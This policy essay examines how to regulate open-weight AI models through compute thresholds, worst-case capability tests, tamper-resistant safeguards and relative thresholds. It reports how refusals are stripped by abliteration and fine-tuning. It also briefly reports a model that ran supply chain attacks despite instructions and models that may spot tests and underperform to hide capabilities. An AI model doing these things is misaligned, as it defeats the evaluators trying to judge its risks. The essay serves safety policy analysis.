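Some early proposals set thresholds low enough to cover models that were already public. In comments to the NTIA, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, proposed regulating any model that met one of several criteria, including 10^23 training operations, 80 billion parameters, and a score of 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. The largest version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, exceeded the compute threshold. It has 70 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8.4 × 10^23 operations. Critics argued that the proposal's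 requirements would have made it impossible to publish such a model. The Center had written that its rules would affect only a small fraction of AI development and that the compute threshold would change as algorithms improved.

The Center for AI Policy, a separate lobbying group in Washington, proposed a licensing scheme with a similar exam score and a limit of about a trillion training tokens. An opponent searched Hugging Face for "Llama-2", found 3,276 models, and asked whether the government would have to review each one.

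The group's representative dropped the data limit and promised to exempt existing open models. He said the group would move to a tiered system in which weaker models would only need to be reported, with a fast track for clearly harmless ones. He still held that the government's power to refuse should start well before a model is capable of catastrophe, because nobody can predict exactly what a model will do before it is trained. He said the government would have authority over all the models that met the definition but would restrict far fewer.

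The group later spoke of forbidding open release above 3 × 10^24 operations or 85% on MMLU. Those thresholds still covered Falcon 180B, which an institute in the United Arab Emirates had already published.

The representative's distinction is fair, since a regulator can examine a model and approve it. But even a short wait for permission gives someone who fine-tunes models at the weekend a reason not to bother. A third proposal, by the think tank The Future Society, did not rely on a regulator's discretion. It demanded that developers of models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 operations be able to retract them after deployment, which no open developer can do.

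People still disagree about what the drafters intended. Some defenders of open models saw a campaign against open weights, but according to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral, and the few whose proposals conflict with open weights treat the conflict as collateral damage. Whatever they intended, the drafters could have found the problem by checking their definitions against a list of models in use. The exam-score criteria have held up worst, because a high mark on MMLU shows that a model knows a lot of school and university material, which is poor evidence that it can help someone build a weapon.

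### How a fixed line decays

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose a capability takes C operations today, and the requirement falls by a factor g every year. After t years it takes C / g^t. For a capability that needs 10^26 operations when a law passes, the requirement then falls as follows at two illustrative rates:

| Years after the law passes | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
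|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After two years at the slower rate, a developer could train a model with that capability using about a ninth of the compute, and a law that kept its threshold at 10^26 would not cover it. At the faster rate, the developer would need one thirty-sixth of the compute, which is below even the European threshold.

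The first model with a dangerous new capability will probably still be above the line, because new capabilities tend to appear in the largest training runs. Suppose the line is 10^26 operations and that model takes 10^27. A developer can train an equally capable model at 10^26 about 2.1 years later if the compute required falls threefold a year, or 1.3 years later if it falls sixfold. A fixed line therefore provides a delay, which may be enough if defenders need eighteen months to patch software but is much less useful if they need ten years to prepare for new pathogens.

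The threshold will also cover more models that nobody needs to worry about. As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations, and some will build models no more capable than those already free to download.

The FRONTIER Act allows for only one of these two problems. Its regulator, a new under secretary of commerce, may raise the compute line but not lower it. Yet the bill directs the under secretary to aim for the level that best separates dangerous models from harmless ones, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are mostly a reason to lower the line. An under secretary who concluded that models at 2 × 10^25 had become dangerous could publish that finding, but only Congress could lower the line to cover them.

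There are three arguments for the one-way power. Without it, the law would gradually spread from a handful of rich laboratories to many ordinary firms, and the regulator's staff would spend their time on paperwork for unremarkable models. Developers can also plan a training run without fearing that an official will lower the threshold halfway through. Some legislators will also think that only an elected body should extend a law to companies it was not written for.

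This is a reasonable case for a disclosure law, where missing a model means the public lacks a report for a while. It is weaker for a restriction on open release, because a developer who publishes the weights of a dangerous model just below the threshold can't take them back when Congress eventually acts.

Other drafters have allowed changes in either direction. The European Commission can adjust the EU threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and it can designate an unusually efficient model individually without changing the threshold. The 2024 Senate bill would have required the Commerce Department to recommend changes in the definition to Congress, based on what models could do. A drafter who wants to keep regulation from gradually expanding could allow the threshold to be lowered but require a public finding, a delay, or a vote in Congress.

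Changing the training compute threshold does not address compute that people use after training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) include inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it, among the loopholes in compute thresholds. Some models give better answers when they run for longer on a problem. The people who download such a model decide how long it runs, and the training total does not include the compute they use.

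### Fine-tunes, merges and distilled models

A rule that covers a model must also address the versions other people make by modifying it. The original developer is easy to identify and can test the model before publishing it. The people who modify it may number in the thousands and be hard to identify, but they, unlike the developer, know what they changed.

SB 1047 put much of the burden on the original developer, who had to guard against unsafe modifications and be able to shut the model down. The shutdown duty applied only to copies and derivatives that the developer "controlled". Fenwick thought it was unclear what "controlled" meant once the weights were public, and feared this uncertainty would discourage open release.

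The Commission holds a person who modifies someone else's model to a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A modifier of DeepSeek-V3 would have to train it on nearly five trillion more tokens to reach that threshold. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens, which would be a substantial project for a small company, takes about 1/15,000 of the original compute. If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach the threshold at present.

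The one-third rule exempts almost every harmless adaptation, as intended, but it also exempts the modification that matters most for misuse, because removing a model's safeguards takes only a small amount of fine-tuning. The Commission says the aim is to capture significant changes in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and removing the safeguards could change the systemic risk a great deal. The threshold is only "indicative", so the Commission might make an exception, but it would be hard to apply one to an anonymous account on Hugging Face. In practice, the original developer has to consider what others will do with the weights.

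The Senate bill of 2024, by contrast, counted anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model as a developer, however little fine-tuning they did. If a company had trained a model with 10^26 operations and a student had adapted it to write in Welsh, the bill would have regulated both as developers.

The FRONTIER Act is less clear. Its compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This could mean that a fine-tuned copy's total includes the compute used to train the original model. The Welsh student would then be a frontier developer, who would have to publish a report and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. But the bill's definition of a frontier developer requires an entity to have trained a frontier model using the necessary compute, and the student's own share would be tiny. Excluding the student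 seems the more sensible reading, but the bill should make it explicit. The spending tiers don't solve the problem, because the duty to publish a report applies to developers of any size.

The bill is clearer about a developer that opens its own model. It lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires a new report. A company that has offered a model through an API for six months would therefore have to publish a new report before or when it released the weights. GLM-5.3's move from access for vetted partners to free download would require at least one further report if the model were above the threshold. However, the bill imposes no waiting period, so the report could appear a minute before the weights.

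People can merge several models by combining their weights, for example by averaging them, which takes almost no compute. The Commission counts the total compute that went into all the combined weights. Merging three independently trained models of 4 × 10^24 operations each would therefore produce a model counted at 1.2 × 10^25, above the European threshold, although it may be no more capable than the originals. If the three are fine-tunes of the same original, it would be sensible to count that original once, but the guidelines don't spell this out. It is also unclear who would be responsible for the merged model, because the person who merged the models used far less than a third of the compute that went into any one of them.

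Whoever trains a distilled model is its developer, so responsibility is easy to assign. But the new model, usually called the student, can pick up much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. When counting the student's training compute, the Commission leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model but includes the compute used to generate private training examples, at about two operations per active parameter for each token.

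Suppose a model with 500 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens of training examples, which takes 10^24 operations. Training a student model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, including those examples, takes another 9 × 10^23. The total of 1.9 × 10^24 is less than a fifth of the European threshold, even if the stronger model took 10^26 operations to train. The FRONTIER Act does not mention distillation, and a student trained from scratch is not clearly a modification of another model.

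Adding the stronger model's compute to the student's total would close this gap, but regulators often couldn't apply such a rule. A company that buys outputs through an API usually can't know how much compute went into the model that produced them. Chatbot outputs are also all over the web, so nearly every new model learns from them to some extent. Whether the rule covered Kimi K3 could depend on whether Kratsios was right to accuse Moonshot of distillation, and the regulator would have to establish that from evidence Moonshot holds. Testing what the student can do avoids that inquiry, because the result doesn't depend on where the student learned it.

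## Testing for dangerous capabilities before release

A model's score on a safety test can depend almost entirely on which copy the testers use. In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, reported how more than 130 models responded to 627 requests that an attack planner might make. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, scored 97 out of 100, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. An abliterated copy, whose weights had been edited to stop it refusing requests, scored about 3.

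The edited copy presumably contains no more information about attacks than the original. The figure of 97 is reassuring about people who use the model as Meta released it, but anyone with worse intentions can get the edited version. In late September, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models without safeguards.

A score of 3 doesn't prove the edited copy is dangerous either. According to CBS News, the benchmark measures only whether a model complies. A model that never refuses can still give useless advice. Refusals also depend on who users say they are. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that users who said they were terrorists got a usable answer just under 2% of the time, while those who claimed to be safety researchers got one 16.9% of the time.

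Refusals can even prevent testers from finding out what a model can do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, another non-profit, couldn't finish a benchmark of hacking tasks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing. Opus 4.7 is a closed model, so its refusals still protect the public after the test. If Anthropic published the weights, the unfinished benchmark would show nothing about what a downloader could get the model to do.

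A restriction that relied on ordinary safety scores would be easy to satisfy. The developer could train the model to refuse harmful requests, pass the test and publish the weights, and someone else would remove the refusals within days. Worst-case testing is meant to address this problem. Testers remove the model's safeguards and train it to improve its dangerous skills, then examine it.

### The steps of a worst-case test

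Testers first choose a dangerous task and decide what kind of attacker to assume, including the attacker's skill and money. They can't ask anyone to grow a pathogen, so they substitute a harmless task that needs the same skill, such as finding the mistake in an ordinary laboratory procedure. They also give the test to human experts or to models that are already available, because they need a baseline to tell whether a score of 60% is good or poor.

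The testers then remove the model's refusals, so that a score of zero means it can't do the task. They train it on relevant examples and give it the tools an attacker would have, such as a web browser. Finally, they test it on questions they kept out of the training and compare the result with the baseline.

Test results can be wrong in either direction. If the testers have too little data or skill, the model looks safer than it would be with users who have more of either. If the model can look up the answers online, it looks more capable than it is.

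### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b for dangerous capabilities before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not train a comparable model from scratch but could train this one much further. They used OpenAI's own training methods, which are probably better than most attackers'. Removing the model's refusals of harmful requests took little effort and did not noticeably weaken its other abilities.

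In biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, some of which a novice could not have put together. One of their tests covers five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. Human experts score roughly 20% on it, and the fine-tuned model scored higher. The released version scored about zero because it always refused, so an evaluator who tested only that version would have missed the capability.

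Experts still outperformed the fine-tuned model at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On one test, an expert at the 80th percentile scores 54%, and the model scored lower even though the team had built training data specifically for the skill. For another test, biologists with PhDs wrote up procedures that they had carried out themselves and that nobody could find online, so a model with a browser can't look up the answers.

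The team also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3, then a leading closed model from OpenAI, that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards making a known biological threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how scientists gain at the bench, but scored below o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. (Zhang's figure of 1.2 points below o3, quoted earlier, seems to come from the same test, perhaps for a different version of gpt-oss.) On tests by an outside group, SecureBio, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

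The training improved cybersecurity skills much less. The team trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and kept the professional-level ones for the final test, where the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. On five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. The failures came mostly from poor time management, misused tools and abandoning promising approaches, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts when searching published code for security flaws, but probably not when trying to stay unnoticed on a network.

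According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company published the weights after its Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field.

The study is better evidence about marginal risk than about the most that anyone could do with the model. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the study probably understated what attackers could already do with them and overstated what gpt-oss added. That bias works against OpenAI's conclusion, which makes the conclusion more credible. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was small and their tools basic, so a better-equipped team might have got more out of gpt-oss. Attackers will also be able to apply the training methods of 2028 to the same weights. Outsiders ran some of the tests, but OpenAI set the threshold,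 judged whether the model crossed it, and stood to gain from the release.

### Government tests of models from 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested leading Chinese open models in the summer of 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. The model refused most of the overtly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop attacks on known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser.

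AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models. In one of its tests, models attack a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the older closed models whose performance it roughly matched.

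The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together and published their findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 got to step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation has no defenders, so this suggests that K3 could break into small, badly protected networks once somebody had given it a way in. On the browser test K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, but K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws. The strongest models managed it on 20. (CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21% on the same test earlier that month, so a gap of two or three points may mean very little.)

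A stronger open model was available by September. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks on the browser software in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Mythos. These are Anthropic's figures, and Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but CAISI had reached a similar view that month. The released version of GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models. Anthropic then abliterated a copy, modifying it to suppress refusals, and its refusal rate fell to 6%.

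None of the institutes' tests of GLM-5.2 and K3 was a worst-case test. CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 without its built-in safeguards, and it describes its misuse results as a lower bound. AISI made no special effort to improve the models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. This may not matter much in cybersecurity, because the models rarely refused and OpenAI's extra training had added little to gpt-oss. It matters more in biology, where CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than American models did. CAISI checked only whether those answers were detailed, not whether they were correct, so its report does not show regulators how much GLM-5.2 could help someone make a pathogen.

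Such tests are rare partly because of the computing power they require. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning takes so much computing power that worst-case tests are difficult to run across thousands of models. This is less of an obstacle for a rule that covers only a handful of very large models.

### Safeguards that survive modification

A developer whose model fails a worst-case test might ask to add better safeguards and test it again. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard built into the weights survives deliberate modification. Ideally, removing the safeguard would cost almost as much as training the model from scratch, so that only those who could build their own model could remove it.

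Researchers are a long way from building safeguards that resist tampering. One approach, unlearning, trains a finished model to lose its dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues cite research which found that unlearning tends to hide the knowledge without erasing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples can bring it back. Even if the knowledge is gone, a user can supply it in the prompt, and a capable model can use it. The usual tests of such safeguards have also made them look more durable than they are. A rule that gave credit for tamper resistance would need testers who try seriously to break the safeguard, with a stated budget, and who report the resources it took. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to publish a similar report before every release.

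Filtering the training data looks more promising. If the model never sees the dangerous material, fine-tuning has nothing to reactivate, and an attacker has to teach the model the subject from the beginning. According to Tse and colleagues, models trained on filtered data hold out against harmful fine-tuning much better than models that developers patch afterwards, and perform as well on unrelated tasks. (A virologist's tasks are not unrelated, so some legitimate users probably lose out.)

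A filter on training data has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved the material from several biological datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect. The model did about as well on biological tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that cut. Perhaps a model can learn most of what the datasets contain from half the material.

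Filtering also doesn't block information that reaches the model at run time. An attacker can connect a filtered model to a search engine or give it a folder of scientific papers, and the model can read, summarise and reason about material it may not have learned in training. This is a serious gap, because Wallace and colleagues attribute most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. Filtering should help most with knowledge that is hard to find or that nobody has written down clearly, and least with facts that are easy to find online. Testers should therefore give a filtered model a browser and relevant documents, as an attacker would.

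Tse and colleagues also mention an experiment in which researchers confined certain capabilities to separate parts of a model during training, so that a developer could leave those parts out of the release. So far the method has worked only on a small scale.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Suppose the testers have a reliable score. Someone still has to decide which score is too high. The most developed attempt to do this for open models is the framework that Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.AI published in 2026. Its authors, Tse and colleagues, ask developers to weigh four factors:

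- **Deployment environment:** where and how people will run the model, and what oversight there will be.
- **Threat source:** who or what might cause harm with it, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with the resources of a developer.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do without safeguards, including what a well-resourced actor could add by fine-tuning.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand or recover from the harm, for example through DNA screening or good network security.

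The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of it society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds what society can absorb. The framework covers misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control over AI systems, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

Open models arguably need lower capability thresholds than closed ones. An open release reaches every kind of attacker at once, without the controls that protect a hosted model, so the same capability leads to more harm.

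The argument is sound, but Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the threshold should be for open models. That depends on how well the safeguards on closed models work, which their framework does not estimate. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 100 people will try to use a model for an attack, that none would succeed without its help, and that a government will accept one expected success. If the weights are open, all 100 get help, so the government can accept a model that gives each of them a 1% chance of success. If the model is hosted and its safeguards stop 90 people, only 10 get help and the acceptable chance is 10%, which makes the open threshold a tenth of the closed one. If the safeguards stop only 50 people, the acceptable chance for the hosted model is 2%, and the open threshold is half the closed one.

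The framework then sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after somebody has removed the model's safeguards or fine-tuned it for harm, so the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with precautions, so the developer restricts access or widens it in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

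The text contains no numbers for any of this, such as a test score that separates green from yellow, and it refers readers to a companion document for the red lines. Developers are supposed to set thresholds by "holistic judgment" of the four factors, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and an outsider could not show that either was wrong. It is also unclear how a yellow model becomes an open one. Most of the precautions that make a yellow model tolerable stop working once the developer publishes the weights, so the model must move into the green zone first. Tse and colleagues cite the staged release of GLM-5.3 as a good example, but they do not report which zone the model was in or what result would have kept the weights private.

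The framework would also need a rule about whose resilience counts. Tse and colleagues write that the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on the society that receives it, but an open release reaches every country at once. A rich country that screens DNA orders and patches its hospitals' computers might cope with a model that a poorer country could not, and the developer can't publish it in only one of them.

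This vagueness matters less in advice to developers than it would in law. A company can use the four factors as a checklist and decide for itself, but a regulator who fined a company for releasing a yellow model would have to prove in court that the model belonged in that category.

### When the test gets it wrong

Even with a precise threshold, the test will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that developers want to release 20 models, of which 2 are dangerous. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. On average:

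- dangerous models blocked: 2 × 0.8 = 1.6
- dangerous models missed: 2 × 0.2 = 0.4
- safe models blocked: 18 × 0.1 = 1.8

More than half of the 3.4 blocked models are safe, even though the test sounds fairly accurate, because the regulator tests many more safe models than dangerous ones. The imbalance would be far worse without a filter, such as a compute threshold, to reduce the number of models tested. If the regulator tested 1,000 models, including the same 2 dangerous ones, the test would block about 100 safe models.

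Nobody can recall an open release, so the chance that at least one dangerous model gets out is a more useful figure than the average of 0.4 missed models. If the test's errors on the two models are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. They may well not be independent. If both models are dangerous because of a skill that the test doesn't cover, it will miss them both.

The regulator can move the line. If it blocks models at a lower score, it catches more of the dangerous ones and also stops more of the safe ones. The original test appears here with two invented alternatives:

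| Line | Dangerous models caught | Safe models cleared | Dangerous models missed | Safe models blocked | Chance that at least one dangerous model gets out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 98% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 64% |
| Original | 80% | 90% | 0.4 | 1.8 | 36% |
| Strict | 95% | 70% | 0.1 | 5.4 | 10% |

Moving from the original line to the strict one stops another 0.3 dangerous models and 3.6 safe ones, or 12 safe models for each dangerous one. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a dangerous release would do. Someone who expects it to contribute to a pandemic will readily accept the tradeoff, but probably not someone who expects a few more break-ins. Reducing both errors at once requires a better test.

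Nobody knows the real percentages. To measure how often a test catches dangerous models, a regulator needs models it already knows are dangerous. It could have one team secretly train a dangerous skill into a model and see whether another team finds it, but this would show only how well the test finds the kinds of skills someone thought to plant.

Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI named this as the main limitation of its September 2026 test of the model, which may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. AISI was testing what the model would do unprompted. In a capability test, the concern is that a model will underperform and be wrongly judged safe. Training the model for the task should help, since it rewards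 good performance, but the model may still not reveal everything it can do. Changing the threshold would help little, because a model that hides a skill completely will pass at almost any threshold.

### Who has to prove what

Many test results will be inconclusive, and the decision will then depend on who has the burden of proof. *Beyond the Binary* proposes opening models only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated, which puts the burden on the developer. This is reasonable because the developer has the model, knows how it was made and profits from the release. Mistakenly delaying a release is also easier to correct than mistakenly allowing one, because a release can't be undone.

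A developer may be unable to prove that its model is safe. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang also reports that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately funded state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. If a company with Anthropic's resources can't rule out a danger in its own model, a strict duty to prove safety could amount to a ban on all the most capable open models. A legislature that wants such a ban should say so and not present it as a testing requirement.

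If the regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, every inconclusive result ends in a release, and a developer who tests carelessly gets more inconclusive results.

A rule could split the burden of proof between the developer and the regulator. The developer would have to carry out a specified worst-case test competently and hand over the results before publishing the weights. To block release, the regulator would then have to show that the results crossed a stated threshold. This removes the reward for careless testing and doesn't require anyone to prove a negative, but it still allows release when a good test gives an unclear result. For biology, where one mistake could cause enormous harm, a legislature might require the developer to show that a model scoring close to the threshold is safe, and accept that this will block some safe models.

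## Thresholds set relative to models already available

Suppose a regulator blocks the publication of every model that scores above 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and a developer abroad then publishes one that scores 70%. The rule still stops domestic developers from publishing a model that scores 65%, although anybody can download a better one. A relative threshold avoids this problem by comparing each new model with those already available, so the threshold rises as the available models improve.

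One design lets a developer publish any model that is no more capable than the best one the public can already download. Another makes open developers wait for a set time after a capability first appears in a closed model, so that software firms, hospitals and health agencies can prepare.

If every developer in the world followed the no-more-capable rule literally, the best open model would never improve, because nobody could release a better one. The rule makes more sense as a fast track, in which models that meet it are approved automatically and a regulator examines the rest.

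### The American export rule of January 2025

The US government once wrote a relative threshold into its export controls. On 13 January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but it also created an export category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Under the rule, as archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a company needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with some exceptions. BIS would normally refuse a licence if the recipient was headquartered outside the United States and 18 allies and partners.

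The controls started at 10^26 training operations. BIS's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), exempted all open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if they took more than 10^26 operations to train. The second exemption follows from marginal risk, since a foreign army gains little from buying weights that are worse than the ones it can download.

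The rule did not restrict open release. Its guidelines for data centres state explicitly that they do not prevent "intentional publication" of weights. A company would probably not have got a licence to send its best model to one bank in Brazil, but it could have published the same weights, making them available to the bank and everyone else in the country. Publishing them would also have raised the threshold for its rivals, who could then have exported any closed model that fell below it.

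An exporter had to find the most advanced published model, judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", and work out how many operations a developer would need to train a model as capable. If the exporter's own model had taken fewer operations, the control did not apply. For example, if matching the best published model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the threshold as floating upwards with published models.

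A relative threshold written in operations has the same weaknesses as a fixed one, and it works badly when the best open model was trained efficiently. DeepSeek-V3 took only about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train. Suppose a model like it is the best open model, and a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a closed model that turns out worse. The press release implies that the closed model is exempt, because it is less powerful than one that anybody can download. But on a natural reading of the rule itself, the control still applies, because the company used far more operations than it needed to match the open model. A lawyer could argue that "needed" refers to a typical developer and not the most efficient one.

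The rule also allowed companies some extra training when they built closed models on top of open ones, but two law firms give different figures for the limit. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) puts it at 10^25 operations or 10% of the training total, whichever is higher. ArentFox Schiff gives 2.5 × 10^25 or 25%. A company that added 2 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 would reach a total of 1.1 × 10^26, above the rule's threshold. It would need a licence under WilmerHale's figures but not under ArentFox Schiff's.

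Exporters could make the comparison themselves, using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department. They could also ask BIS to confirm the result. The rule did not name the benchmarks, so an exporter that classified its own model had some freedom to choose benchmarks on which the open model did well.

The rule was never tested in practice. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not believe any existing model met the criteria. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS began to rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden* (2025). BIS said it would make the rescission official in the Federal Register and issue a replacement later.

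### Chinese models as the reference line

On 13 July 2026, the Washington Post reported that the US government and AI companies were discussing a similar idea for open models. The framework under discussion might use the leading Chinese open models as a reference point, and American models that did not exceed them could have a simpler path to release.

The evidence for this is thin. *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor*, an essay tracing the story, notes that the Post relied on a single anonymous source. There was no draft, agency document or White House confirmation, and nobody knew whether officials would compare models on cybersecurity, programming or a mixture. Others nevertheless retold the story as a rule that American models must not surpass Chinese ones. The White House later reportedly left open-weight models out of its voluntary testing programme, so the programme can't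 compare American open-weight models with Chinese ones and doesn't confirm the story either.

The idea is still worth examining because the best available model will often be Chinese. Whether a threshold set by foreign releases defeats a restriction depends on the restriction's purpose.

If the aim is to keep a capability from criminals and terrorists, a threshold set relative to available models rises only after the restriction has failed at that level. Once an available Chinese model can do something dangerous, withholding an American model with the same capability prevents little further harm. The restriction can still do some good above the threshold, until the next foreign release.

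The design will suit someone who wants a limit on how dangerous open models become much less well, because the least cautious capable developer anywhere in the world sets the limit for everyone. A government could take years to build a testing regime, and a company in Hangzhou or Abu Dhabi could then raise its threshold with a single release.

A cap at the Chinese level would be counterproductive as a way of staying ahead of China. It would prevent American open models from taking the lead, leave Chinese ones unrestricted, and give customers who want the best open model a reason to consider Chinese ones. A fast track would do less damage, because American developers could still publish stronger models after passing an examination.

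The essay distinguishes how dangerous a capability is from how widely available it already is, and argues that a government may have to consider both. A drafter could combine them by blocking only models that cross a fixed danger threshold and also exceed what is already available. This rule would allow a harmless model that beat every other open model at translating poetry, with no dispute over which model to compare it against. It would also allow a dangerous model that added nothing to what people can already get.

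### Choosing the model to compare with

Which available model is best depends on the test, since one open model may lead in biology and another in hacking. A combined benchmark, like the one in the export rule, could allow the release of a new model that is average at most things but unusually good at virology. To guard against misuse, the regulator needs a separate reference model for each dangerous skill.

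The new model and the available model it is compared with must also go through the same worst-case test. Otherwise the new one will seem to add more danger than it does, as gpt-oss probably did in OpenAI's study. Someone must then pay to test another company's model, and that company may be foreign and have no interest in helping. The regulator doesn't need the company's permission, because the weights are already available. It could test each new leading model once and publish the scores, so that developers don't have to repeat the work and can't each choose the comparison that suits them.

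Two equally capable models can pose different levels of danger. Suppose the best open model needs a rack of expensive chips, and a developer wants to publish one that is just as good at hacking but runs on a gaming computer. The new model would pass a rule that requires it to be no more capable than existing open models, even though many more people could use it. *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* raises the same concern, noting that an American model could add scale, reliability or ease of access even after a foreign developer had released an equally capable one. A better test would compare what an attacker with a stated budget could do with each model.

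Drafters would also have to decide whether an illegally released model counts as available when the threshold is set. If it does, a developer could publish a forbidden model, pay the fine and make its own next model lawful. If it doesn't, other developers would be held to a threshold that no longer reflects what people can download. Drafters could let the release raise the threshold for everyone except the company responsible and its affiliates, which would remove the reward for breaking the rule while keeping the threshold current for other developers.

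Tse and colleagues compare open releases with the best closed models. They want the most intensive evaluation, outside audits and continuous monitoring for an open model that exceeds the closed frontier, standard tests for one that matches it, and lighter measures for one well below it. This directs scarce testers to the models most likely to have new capabilities. But the cutoff for lighter measures rises as closed models improve. If closed models become able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, an open model a year behind them may later be able to do the same, and it will qualify for the lighter measures because it is still a year behind.

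### How small increments add up

A regulator may allow each release to exceed the reference slightly, either to let open models improve or because its tests are imprecise. Each approved model then becomes the new reference. If every release raises some measure of risk by a fraction r, the level after n releases is

R_n = R_0 × (1 + r)^n

where R_0 is the level at the start. With r at 5% and ten releases, 1.05^10 is about 1.63, so the risk has risen by 63%. Fifteen releases would double it. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all came out within about four months in 2026, and at that pace ten leading releases would take a little over a year.

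Even a strict rule with r set at zero can drift, because test scores are imprecise. GLM-5.2's two July scores on the browser-hacking test differed by three points, so a regulator using such a test can't reliably tell whether a new model is two points better than the reference. The regulator has to either reject some models that are no better than the reference or allow some that are better.

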